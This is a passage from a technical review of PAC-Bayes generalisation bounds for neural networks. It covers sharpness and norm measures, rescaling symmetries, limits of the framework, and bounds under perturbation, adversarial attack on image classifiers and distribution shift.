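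The simplest case has two classes, +1 and −1, and a linear classifier. Every input contains a weak signal that reveals its class and a huge number of coordinates that contain only noise. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its class. With suitable constants, the signal contributes 4 to the score of the correct class on every input. On a training example, the noise contributes another 32, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise contributes almost nothing. The classifier therefore gets both kinds of example right, with a score of about 36 on training examples and about 4 on new ones.

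Suppose we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example. The scores become 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets them all wrong. But the noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was just as likely as the original. The classifier has almost no risk yet has an error of 100% on a typical sample, so a uniform bound that covers typical samples and classifiers must allow a gap of nearly 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network that SGD had trained to separate points on two concentric spheres.

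Their result does not apply to PAC-Bayes bounds on the average risk of a random network, but they extend it to derandomised bounds of the kind Neyshabur and colleagues proved. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2020) reply that one can compare the trained classifier with a simpler surrogate that has a good uniform bound. In the linear example, the surrogate could ignore the noise coordinates. The original construction therefore rules out a common method of proof, but one can still explain why the classifier generalises.

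### Correlations across thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of photographed house numbers, varied seven hyperparameters such as width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, and trained every network to the same loss.

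They used Kendall's rank correlation, which checks for every pair of networks whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. The correlation is 1 if all pairs agree, 0.5 if three quarters do, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. A measure could score well overall just by tracking one influential choice, such as depth, so they also calculated the correlation for pairs that differed in a single choice and averaged the results.

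Norm-based measures did badly. Several, including those built from spectral norms, correlated negatively with the generalisation gap, so networks with higher values tended to have smaller gaps. Sharpness measures derived from PAC-Bayes bounds did best. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, point out that the study compared architectures only by changing the width and depth of one design and did not systematically vary the data.

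*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging. It argues that a measure capturing the cause of generalisation should change in the right direction whenever training changes, not only on average. The researchers included changes to the size of the training set and looked for the setting in which each measure did worst. Every measure they tested got the direction wrong every time in at least one setting, so none beat chance by this worst-case standard.

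This standard is severe, because one bad setting outweighs many good ones. But it suits the argument about model growth, which is used to support a specific change to training. Someone who adds weight decay to a network needs to know how it will affect that network, and a quantity that tracks generalisation well on average over other changes may not do so for this one.

Both studies used fairly small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested larger models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, including transformers trained on ImageNet, CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT. They found that adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight perturbation to the size of the weight, correlated poorly with generalisation and more closely with training choices such as the learning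 rate.

They also measured errors under distribution shift, for example on sketches of the objects in ImageNet. In several comparisons, the sharper models made fewer errors on the shifted data, so flatness did not reliably predict how well a model would cope with shift. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning with a low learning rate leaves a model sharp but close to its pretrained weights, which may preserve abilities that help on shifted data. If so, sharpness and distance from the starting weights can rank models differently, even though both raise the complexity term.

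### The same function with different norms

One reason norms and sharpness have a poor record is that they can change while the network's predictions stay the same. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden unit has output w₂ · max(w₁x, 0). If both weights are 1, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input.

The table compares the two versions using a prior centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, 50,000 training examples, and a squared-error loss ½(output − 1)² at x = 1.

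| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared weight norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Distance term (nats) | 100 | 5,000 |
| Complexity term | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the curvatures | 2 | 100.01 |
| Rise in loss under weight noise of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 1 |

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this symmetry to make flat solutions arbitrarily sharp without changing their predictions.

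Rescaling a single unit can change the product of spectral norms, although rescaling whole layers does not. Suppose two layers, each with two units, both have the identity matrix as their weights. If we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the spectral norms become 10 and 1, and their product rises from 1 to 10.

The symmetry makes the complexity term partly arbitrary, though every PAC-Bayes bound still holds. The analyst can lower the bound by rescaling the posterior, because the theorem holds for every posterior and a rescaled one makes the same predictions. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the rescaling with the smallest KL divergence. They prove that for a Gaussian prior centred at zero there is exactly one best rescaling, and that adjusting one unit at a time leads to it.

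The tests of the method used MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. The KL divergence typically fell to a quarter of its value and the bound to half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

Ideally, one would treat all rescaled versions of a network as the same network before measuring the KL divergence. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that this never loosens the bound, but nobody knows how to compute the result for a realistic network, because it involves products of weights along overlapping paths. They also guarantee a unique best rescaling, but only when the prior is centred at zero, and Dziugaite and Roy obtained much better bounds by centring it on the initial weights. The rescaling experiments measured how tight the bounds became, so they do not show whether the rescaled KL divergence tracks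 the generalisation gap any better.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, redefine sharpness instead. They divide each curvature of the loss along the principal directions within one layer by the sum of these curvatures, which gives proportions pᵢ. The Rényi entropy of order α, ln(Σpᵢ^α)/(1 − α), is high when the curvatures are nearly equal, and Rényi sharpness is minus this entropy. For α = 2, four equal curvatures give −1.39, while curvatures of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.06 and count as sharper. Multiplying the layer's weights by 10 divides all its curvatures by 100 and leaves the proportions unchanged. Rescaling a single unit does change them, so the new measure removes only part of the dependence on rescaling.

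Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decays and optimisers. Of the measures they compared, Rényi sharpness had the strongest Kendall correlation with the gap. But they tried about thirty values of α and reported the highest correlation, which overstates how well one could predict the gap of a new network. They tuned the perturbation size of two rival sharpness measures in the same way, so this selection affects the ranking less than the size of the correlations. Another measure, the sum of the logarithms of all the curvatures, had negative correlations of −0.20 to −0.61 in all six tasks, meaning that networks that were sharper by that measure tended to have smaller gaps.

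Their PAC-Bayes theorem does little to explain the strong correlations. In one version, the complexity term is the square root of a fraction whose numerator is −½ times the entropy plus other terms, and whose denominator is about twice the number of examples. For a layer with a million weights, the entropy lies between 0 and 13.8, so it can change the numerator by at most 6.9. With 50,000 examples and the other terms held fixed, this changes the complexity term by less than one percentage point.

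Training with a penalty based on Rényi sharpness gave somewhat better results than earlier methods. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer network reached 75.7% accuracy with the penalty, compared with 72.6% with SGD and 74.9% with the original sharpness-aware method. This is weak evidence that Rényi sharpness itself causes the improvement, because the penalty uses a rough gradient-based approximation and its settings varied between architectures, while those of most rival methods did not.

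### What no measure can do

In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Livni and Moran (2020) studied one of the easiest learning problems, finding the threshold on a line that separates negative points from positive ones. About 300 examples are enough to get the error below 1% with 95% confidence. Yet they proved that for any algorithm that solves this problem, there is a distribution of points for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large, whatever the prior.

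With a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1, a posterior confined to the gap between the closest negative and positive examples has a KL divergence from the prior of at least ln(1/g), where g is the width of the gap. This grows without limit as the gap narrows, although the problem gets no harder. A prior concentrated near the threshold would help, but Livni and Moran show that no prior keeps the bound useful for every arrangement of points.

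The result depends on unlimited precision. If a computer stores the threshold in 64 bits, a uniform prior over all possible values gives a KL divergence of at most 44 nats. With no training errors and δ = 0.05, the kl form then gives a bound of about 1% with 5,000 examples. That is far more than 300 examples, but the bound is still informative. The theorem shows that a large KL divergence need not mean poor generalisation, but not that PAC-Bayes must fail for networks on real computers.

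*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) studies networks large enough to fit any labels. It proves that no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be close to the true risk for all algorithms and all data distributions. Suppose a network fits its training labels perfectly. The labels may follow a rule that the network has learned, or they may be random labels that it has memorised. The training set and the network can be identical in both cases, so a bound high enough to hold in the second case must be loose in the first.

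They proved a trade-off for bounds that may also depend on the training algorithm. Roughly, if an algorithm learns well across a wide enough range of problems, no bound can be tight for it on all of them. These results still allow a bound that is tight for photographs and loose for random labels, but such a bound requires an assumption about the data, which in PAC-Bayes enters through the prior.

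### What counts as an explanation?

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the distribution of training errors among networks drawn from the prior alone determines the lowest bound that any posterior can achieve. The architecture and the geometry of the weights matter only through their effect on this distribution.

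This is because these bounds depend on the posterior only through its average training error and its divergence from the prior. If two networks have the same training error, favouring one of them more than the prior does increases the divergence without reducing the error. The best posterior therefore keeps the prior's relative weighting of the two, and the only remaining choice is how much weight to give each level of training error. A second theorem shows that moving the prior towards networks with lower training error never makes the best bound worse. These results do not apply to some bounds, including those that also use the variance of the losses.

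A bound can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones only if networks drawn from the prior already tend to fit the real labels better. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that the prior must be more than a technical device. They doubt that deep learning has a natural prior of this kind, because the output of a very deep fully connected network with random weights hardly depends on the input.

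They also calculate how much probability the prior must give to networks with a training error below 1.65%. To guarantee an error of at most 1.5% on MNIST, with 60,000 digits and δ = 0.035, this probability must be at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹². A prior that sorts the digits perfectly into ten groups and then labels the groups at random gives such networks a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. With twenty groups, the probability falls to 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too low.

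This threshold applies to an early bound of Catoni's, which is much looser than the kl form when the training error is near zero. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would lower the threshold. The kl form lowers it enormously, giving a bound of 1.5% for networks with no training errors even if their probability under the prior is only about 10⁻³⁹⁰. With the kl form, the prior with twenty groups would give a bound of about 0.1% if its good networks make no training errors. The theorem about the histogram still holds for the kl form, but the claim that the prior must already contain a fair share of good networks becomes much weaker.

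Their criticism of learned priors does not depend on this threshold. They reanalysed fourteen published results that used a prior learned from part of the data. In thirteen, testing the prior on the remaining data gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound, which supports the earlier objection that such bounds explain little.

Valle-Pérez and Louis start from almost the same fact to defend PAC-Bayes. They use the marginal likelihood, the probability that a network drawn from the prior fits every training label. If the posterior is the prior restricted to such networks, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of this probability. With 10,000 examples, a probability of 10⁻⁴³⁴ gives an error bound of about 10%. For random labels in two classes, the average probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which gives a bound of 50%, the error rate of guessing.

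They propose that a good theory should

- predict how the error changes with the complexity of the data, the amount of data, the architecture and the training algorithm;
- give numbers close to the true error;
- be efficient to compute;
- be rigorous.

They tested their bound in over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets. It was non-vacuous and followed changes in the data, training set size and architecture, but it did not capture the effects of network width or optimiser choice. They describe the results on computation and rigour as promising but inconclusive.

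Both papers therefore make the bound depend on how well networks from the prior fit the training data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that PAC-Bayes leaves this fit unexplained, while Valle-Pérez and Louis treat it as a large part of the explanation. The second view is stronger where researchers can estimate the fit independently and it varies correctly between datasets, as it did in these experiments. It does not explain why common architectures favour functions that suit photographs. The marginal likelihood concerns functions rather than weights, so rescaling the weights does not affect it. Weight decay does not affect it either when the prior and training set are fixed, so the second view gives little support to restraint during training.

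Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, defends the framework more broadly in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that simple models can also fit noise perfectly and still generalise on structured data. For example, a high-degree polynomial can fit almost any data, but a penalty that grows with the degree favours a smooth curve if one fits. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias and argues that PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds describe it well, because they penalise complicated solutions without forbidding them.

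Picard-Weibel and colleagues reply that the success of compression bounds reveals more about compression than about PAC-Bayes. The two positions are compatible, since PAC-Bayes can turn a preference for simple networks into a guarantee without explaining why such networks fit real data. Wilson's argument supports limiting a model's description length, but it supports limiting norms or distances only where doing so also makes the solution simpler.

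Description length has correlated strongly with generalisation in recent work. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) divide the training data into 40 blocks of increasing size. They train a network on the first block, measure its loss on the second, train it further on both, measure its loss on the third, and so on. The sum of these losses is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who repeats the same training. Subtracting the final network's total training loss from this sum gives the *prequential regret*, which they interpret as the network's description length.

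Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes, weight decays and dropout rates, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap. An estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training data had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. On CIFAR-100, the regret's correlation with the gap also exceeded 0.9 across 99 networks, although three networks that barely fitted their training data had negative regret, and a description length cannot be negative.

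Part of this success is unsurprising, because each block's loss comes from a network that has not yet trained on that block. The regret therefore largely measures held-out performance at smaller sample sizes, and a network that did badly on unseen pictures throughout training will probably do badly on the test pictures too. Yang and colleagues need no separate test set, which is useful, but the correlation does not show that compression causes generalisation.

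Their theorem for deterministic training does not show it either, because the bound is vacuous whatever the regret. The theorem considers a pool of examples split at random into a training set and a test set. It excludes a given number of test errors only if the probability of the errors being split so unevenly is below δ/(2N), where N is the number of possible splits. Every split has probability 1/N, which is above this threshold, including one that leaves every test example misclassified, so the theorem never excludes a test error of 100%.

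## Which theorems cover perturbed or shifted test data?

The standard PAC-Bayes theorem covers perturbed test data if the training data went through the same perturbation process. Covering other test data requires a further assumption about how they differ from the training data, and usually another term in the bound. The spectral bounds described earlier cover the worst attack within a fixed distance. Other theorems cover random perturbations, new types of perturbation, or a changed test distribution, and they differ most in what the analyst has to know about the test data.

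### Random perturbations of each example

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) studies two-class problems in which each example has its own distribution of perturbations, such as Gaussian noise or an attack followed by a little noise. The paper's averaged risk is the probability of misclassifying a new example after one random perturbation.

Suppose there are m original examples and the analyst makes k perturbed copies of each. Let r(Q) be the average error over all mk copies and R(Q) the averaged risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

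kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ)) / m.

The right-hand side divides by m rather than mk, so making more copies of each photograph does not shrink it. This is because copies of one photograph are not independent. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat because of the dog's pose, it will probably make the same mistake on most noisy copies. If the errors on two copies of the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5, making a hundred copies of every photograph improves the precision of the measured error about as much as doubling the number of photographs.

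Ignoring this dependence can make a bound look far tighter than it is. With 1,000 photographs, 100 copies of each, a KL divergence of 500 nats and δ = 0.05, counting every copy as independent gives a complexity term of 0.05 instead of the correct 0.50.

Viallard and colleagues handle the dependence among copies of the same example with an inequality for dependent data by Ralaivola and colleagues (2010). A shorter way to reach much the same bound is to define the loss on each original example as the average error over its k copies. The m resulting losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so the standard theorem applies to them. Extra copies still help measure each loss accurately and may help training, but only new originals reduce the complexity term.

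In the experiments, Viallard and colleagues trained a weighted vote of decision trees to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. They used about 7,000 digits to learn the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to compute the bound. The attack changed each image by projected gradient descent, up to a Euclidean distance of 1, and then added small random noise.

| Training data | Averaged risk under this attack | Bound |
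|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 26.3% | 57.7% |
| Digits with uniform noise | 15.1% | 35.5% |
| Digits under the same attack | 2.1% | 6.5% |

The empirical risk in all three bounds comes from attacked digits, so the second row does not guarantee that training on noise protects against attacks. For the trees in the last row, the bound is 6.5% for this attack and 4.3% for an iterated version of the fast gradient method. To get a bound for another attack, an analyst must first run that attack on the digits used to compute the bound.

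The averaged risk can also be much lower than the risk under the worst perturbation. If a classifier fails on 1% of the perturbations of every picture, its averaged risk is 1%, but an attacker who finds those perturbations succeeds every time. Viallard and colleagues therefore also bound the probability that at least one of k random perturbations causes an error. For the classifier above, that probability is 63% when k = 100. For the trees trained under attack, the probability was 2.5% and the bound was 14.3%.

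The theory bounds the gap between the averaged and worst-case risks by the total variation distance between the distributions of random and worst-case perturbed examples. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event, and it is very hard to estimate in practice. The measured error under the attack without added noise was 2.8%, below the bound of 6.5%, but this only shows that the error under one attack did not exceed the bound.

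### From random noise to every small perturbation

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) covers the worst perturbation without requiring a search for it. It uses randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. A smoothed classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy version, and returns the most common answer.

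Moving the original picture slightly moves the cloud of noisy versions slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the proportion of each answer cannot change much. If the most common answer has a probability p above one half, no change to the picture shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.64 when p is 90% and 1.16 when p is 99%.

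Mustafa and colleagues count a picture as an error if the smoothed classifier gets it wrong or if the protected distance is shorter than a chosen R. This loss is at least as large as the loss under the worst perturbation of length below R. Each network has one loss value per picture, so the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound applies directly, with the number of original pictures as the sample size.

Mustafa and colleagues tested the method with a network of about 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one of about 41 million on CIFAR-10. They estimated p from 10,000 noisy versions of a picture and averaged the loss over 300 networks drawn from the posterior. The bounds were non-vacuous on both datasets, and they report that the bounds were only slightly higher than the error computed in the same way on test pictures. With σ = 0.25 instead of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 bounds improved for small perturbations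 but became much worse at R = 0.7 and above.

In these experiments, training on CIFAR-10 without penalising the KL divergence lowered the training error but made the bounds vacuous. The prior also had to be learned from 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, because a posterior trained from a data-independent prior did no better than guessing. The earlier objection to learned priors therefore applies here too.

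By this theorem, good performance under Gaussian noise implies protection against every perturbation shorter than R, even if nothing like it occurred in training. But R is small compared with the noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 picture a distance of about 28, while the method can guarantee an R of only about 1.6, even if all 10,000 noisy versions receive the same answer.

Smoothing provides the protection, and the formula for the protected distance holds for any network weights. The KL divergence enters only when the bound is extended from training pictures to new ones. Keeping the divergence small during training can therefore tighten this bound, but it doesn't link noise to other perturbations.

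### When perturbation types or environments are the sample

An analyst can also treat the perturbation types as the sample. Suppose the training types are independent draws from some distribution over types, and let the loss for each type be the model's error rate under it. The PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds the average error rate under a new type from the same distribution, where the sample size N is the number of training types.

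The table shows what this means for δ = 0.05, assuming that the posterior equals the prior, so that the KL divergence is zero.

| Types in training | Complexity term, square-root form | Bound with no training errors, kl form |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Maurer proves the estimate for N of at least 8, but direct calculation shows that it also holds for N = 3. Using the exact value at N = 3 instead of the estimate lowers 0.84 only to 0.82.

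A better theorem could not help much when the test data covers only three types of perturbation. Suppose a model fixed in advance fails completely on 63% of types and handles the rest perfectly. It has a 5% chance of handling three randomly chosen types, so three successes cannot rule out a 63% failure rate with 95% confidence. Using a million photographs instead of a thousand gives a more precise estimate of the error rate under each type, but it doesn't increase the number of types tested.

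A trained network's KL divergence is also far above zero. In the earlier example, a divergence of 5,000 nats and 50,000 training examples gave a complexity term of 0.22. Getting the same value here would take about 50,000 types of perturbation.

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) obtained useful bounds for robots by keeping the KL divergence very small. An environment here is anything outside the robot that affects its task, such as an arrangement of obstacles or an object to pick up. They assume that training and test environments are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, and that the designer can run or simulate the robot in every training environment.

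In one experiment, a simulated ground robot had to drive through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders, using a sensor that measured distances in 20 directions. The posterior was a distribution over only 50 simple steering rules, so its KL divergence from a uniform prior cannot exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats. With 100 training environments and δ = 0.01, the bound on the collision rate was 17.8%, and the actual rate was about 8.7%. With 10,000 environments, the bound was 9.6% and the actual rate was 8.3%.

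The approach also gives guarantees for larger policies, though looser ones. For a robot arm, Majumdar and colleagues trained the last three layers of a network on 2,000 objects and obtained a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new objects. For a small drone, they used 1,000 simulated environments to compute a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone then completed 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to test it closely.

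This kind of theorem can cover a new perturbation type without any data from it, but it assumes that perturbation types are sampled at random. That assumption held in the cylinder experiment because a program drew the obstacles at random. Researchers who perturb photographs usually choose noise, blur and fog because these are familiar and easy to program. Nobody drew them from a distribution, so it's unclear which new types the bound would cover.

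Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error across perturbation types. With a bound of 6%, a model can still fail on every picture under one type, as long as that type makes up no more than 6% of the distribution.

### When the test distribution changes

Majumdar and colleagues extend their theorem to test data from a different distribution by assuming that the KL divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is at most B. This divergence is between distributions of data, unlike the one in the complexity term, which is between distributions over models.

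The ordinary kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound first gives an upper limit c on the risk under the training distribution. The risk under the test distribution is then at most the largest c′ for which kl(c′‖c) ≤ B. This works because two distributions with a small KL divergence cannot give very different probabilities to the same event, such as a collision.

They tested it by making the cylinders larger, which raised the average radius by 0.11 metres and gave B = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary bound on the collision rate was 7.0% for the original obstacles, and the extended bound was 19.7% for the shifted distribution. The actual collision rate after the shift was 8.2%. More data cannot close this gap, because even if the designer knew the actual rate before the shift exactly (about 5.4%), the same B would still allow a rate of about 17% after it.

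Majumdar and colleagues could calculate B because they had designed both distributions. For perturbed pictures, B quickly becomes too large for the bound to be useful. If we treat a CIFAR-10 picture and its Gaussian noise together as one example, raising σ from 0.10 to 0.11 gives a KL divergence of about 30 nats, by the width term of the Gaussian formula. If c is 5%, any B above ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, makes the bound vacuous. Increasing σ by just over 3% reaches that limit.

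Lowering the noise level σ from 0.10 to 0.09 gives a divergence of about 32 nats, although weaker noise is usually easier to handle. A large divergence therefore doesn't mean that the model will fail. If the test data include inputs that are impossible under the training distribution, the divergence is infinite.

### Using unlabelled test data

Domain adaptation means learning from labelled data in one domain to make predictions in another. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2016) shows how unlabelled test inputs can help with this in two-class problems.

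Draw two classifiers independently from Q. Let d be the probability that they disagree on an example, and e the probability that both are wrong. When two classifiers disagree in a two-class problem, exactly one of them is wrong, so

R(Q) = d/2 + e.

The analyst can estimate d on the test distribution without knowing any labels. The joint error e does need labels, so the theorem carries it over from the training distribution. In its simplest form, the bound is

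R_test(Q) ≤ d_test/2 + β·e_train + η.

Here β is the largest ratio of a labelled example's density under the test distribution to its density under the training distribution. η bounds the error on test examples that could not occur under the training distribution. PAC-Bayes inequalities then replace d_test and e_train with finite-sample estimates plus complexity terms.

Suppose the classifiers disagree on 10% of test inputs, both err on 2% of examples from the training distribution, and β is 3. The bound is then 5% + 6% = 11%, plus η and the complexity terms.

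Estimating β is harder than estimating d. If the perturbation leaves the labelling rule unchanged, β depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled data are enough in principle, but density ratios are very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. Unlabelled data cannot give the error in η, which requires either labels from the new region or an assumption that the region is negligible.

When σ rises from 0.10 in training to 0.11 at test time, the density ratio has no upper limit, because it keeps growing with the length of the noise vector. Another version of the theorem uses the ratio's root mean square, β, and the square root of e_train. For CIFAR-10 images, β is about 10¹⁵.

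The analyst also cannot drop the joint error and rely on disagreement alone. If fog makes every classifier answer "truck", they never disagree, but they are wrong on every picture of something else. An earlier 2013 bound by the same group compares the disagreement on the two distributions instead of using a density ratio, but it also leaves a remainder that requires test labels.

### Measuring the shift by distance

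Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If moving an example by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then a shift of at most ρ raises the expected loss by at most Lρ. Their bound is therefore the sum of the training loss, Lρ and a complexity term, with L averaged over the posterior.

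The Wasserstein distance can be finite even if the test data include inputs that were impossible in training. For example, raising the noise level σ on CIFAR-10 images from 0.10 to 0.11 shifts the data by a distance of at most 0.55. Whether that shift is harmless depends on the loss's Lipschitz constant L, so arguments that limit how fast the loss can change often rely on small weight norms. The error rate has no finite L, so a classifier would again need a smoother loss.

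Herceg and Antunes work with linear control systems, where a controller is designed to keep a system steady despite random disturbances. L is then the spectral norm of the matrix that maps the disturbances to the weighted states and control inputs that make up the loss. The designer knows the system's equations and can therefore calculate L without test data. The designer can also reduce L by choosing a different controller, whereas B in the bound of Majumdar and colleagues is the same for every policy.

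But ρ is an assumption. Each disturbance in the numerical example has 22 numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, so its typical length is about 0.09. Herceg and Antunes set ρ to 0.08 and shifted the average disturbance by no more than that. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound fell below the measured test cost at every training set size, while the bound with Lρ stayed above it. The controllers trained with the extra term also had a lower cost after the shift.

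The ordinary bound fails in this example, which shows that step 2 of the argument does not cover shifted data. The extended bound holds, but this is less informative because the theorem already guarantees it, with high probability, for any shift within ρ. The example does not show how a designer could choose ρ for a real system whose future disturbances are unknown.

### Using labelled data from the new distribution

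The analyst can avoid assumptions about the shift by collecting labelled test data. Zhu and colleagues do this to extend their bound for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to prompts from a different distribution. They need a sample of prompts from that distribution and anything required to check the answers automatically. The choice of model must not depend on this sample.

The bound then no longer includes the fine-tuned model's description length, only a sampling error. With 1,000 new prompts, one answer to each and δ = 0.05, the true accuracy is at most 3.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy, by Hoeffding's inequality. This margin is the same however much training changed the model, so it doesn't support the argument about model growth.

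A small sample may be enough to adapt a model if the change has a simple structure. In *AdaRL*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) train a game-playing agent in several versions of an environment and describe the differences between versions with a few numbers. In the video game Pong, these could be screen rotation and the amount of image noise. In a new version, the agent estimates the relevant numbers from a few samples and applies the matching policy without further training.

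Huang and colleagues prove which of these numbers the policy needs, assuming that all versions share the same underlying structure. In the Pong example, it needs the rotation but not the noise level. Their proof identifies the information sufficient for choosing a policy, but does not bound the error after a given number of samples. It also does not cover changes that these few numbers cannot describe.

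The table compares what each theorem assumes and what it adds to the ordinary bound.

| Theorem | Assumption about the test data | Added term or change | Test data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viallard and colleagues | Same random perturbation process as in the data used for the bound | None, but the sample size counts originals only | None |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Any perturbation shorter than R | None, but pictures without a guaranteed distance of R count as errors | None |
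| Majumdar and colleagues, new environments | Environments from the same distribution | None, but the sample size counts environments | None |
| Majumdar and colleagues, shifted environments | KL divergence from the training distribution at most B | An allowance that grows with B | None for the calculation, but B needs a justification |
| Germain and colleagues | Density ratio at most β wherever the distributions overlap | Half the test disagreement, a factor β on the joint error, and η | Unlabelled inputs for the disagreement, and labels or assumptions for β and η |
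| Herceg and Antunes | Wasserstein distance at most ρ | Lρ | None for L, but ρ needs a justification |
| Zhu and colleagues, new prompts | A sample from the new distribution, independent of the choice of model | Sampling error only, with no complexity term | Prompts with checkable answers |

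## Does limiting model growth protect against unseen perturbations in theory?

The theorems in the previous section apply to new perturbations either by assuming something about them or by using data from them, and a small KL divergence is not a substitute for either. Several papers nevertheless present constraining the weights as a defence against conditions absent from training. This could help through a statistical mechanism or a geometric one. Some of these papers prove a theorem about the statistical mechanism, though their results may owe more to the geometric one.

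### The statistical and the geometric mechanism

In the PAC-Bayes theorem, a smaller KL divergence tightens the bound on the generalisation gap for the training distribution. The complexity term depends on the prior, the posterior and the sample size, so it has the same value whether a test image is noisy, blurred or clean.

The geometric mechanism limits how much the scores can change when the input changes. Let Π be the product of the spectral norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices. An input perturbation of length r changes the output vector by at most Πr, and the difference between two scores by at most √2·Πr. If the network has margin γ on a picture, its prediction therefore stays the same under every perturbation shorter than γ/(√2·Π). With a margin of 1, this safe radius is 0.71 for Π = 1 and 0.07 for Π = 10. The guarantee depends only on the perturbation's length, so it also covers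 types of perturbation that were absent from training.

The guarantee depends on the margin as well as the norms. Halving the weights of the last layer halves both γ and Π, so the safe radius stays the same. Smaller norms help if the margin stays fixed or shrinks more slowly than the norms.

The safe radius is also small compared with many everyday disturbances. Adding 0.2 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture makes it somewhat brighter and moves it a distance of 11, about as far as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2. No classifier can have a safe radius that large around every picture if some pictures from different classes lie close together. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 10 apart, the safe radius around at least one of them is 5 or less.

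### A linear example

Let the label y be 1 or −1 and the input be (y, y), so either coordinate alone determines the label. A linear rule with weights (w₁, w₂) predicts the sign of the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The table lists five rules that classify these inputs correctly. The two middle columns show how far one coordinate must shift against the label before the score reaches zero, and the last column shows the radius within which shifts in any direction are safe.

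| Weights | Norm | Score for y = 1 | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | never | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | never | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| (101, −100) | 142 | 1 | 0.01 | never | 0.007 |

The rules (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same norm and, with a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the same KL divergence. Their weaknesses are opposite, but the complexity term does not indicate which shift will break which rule.

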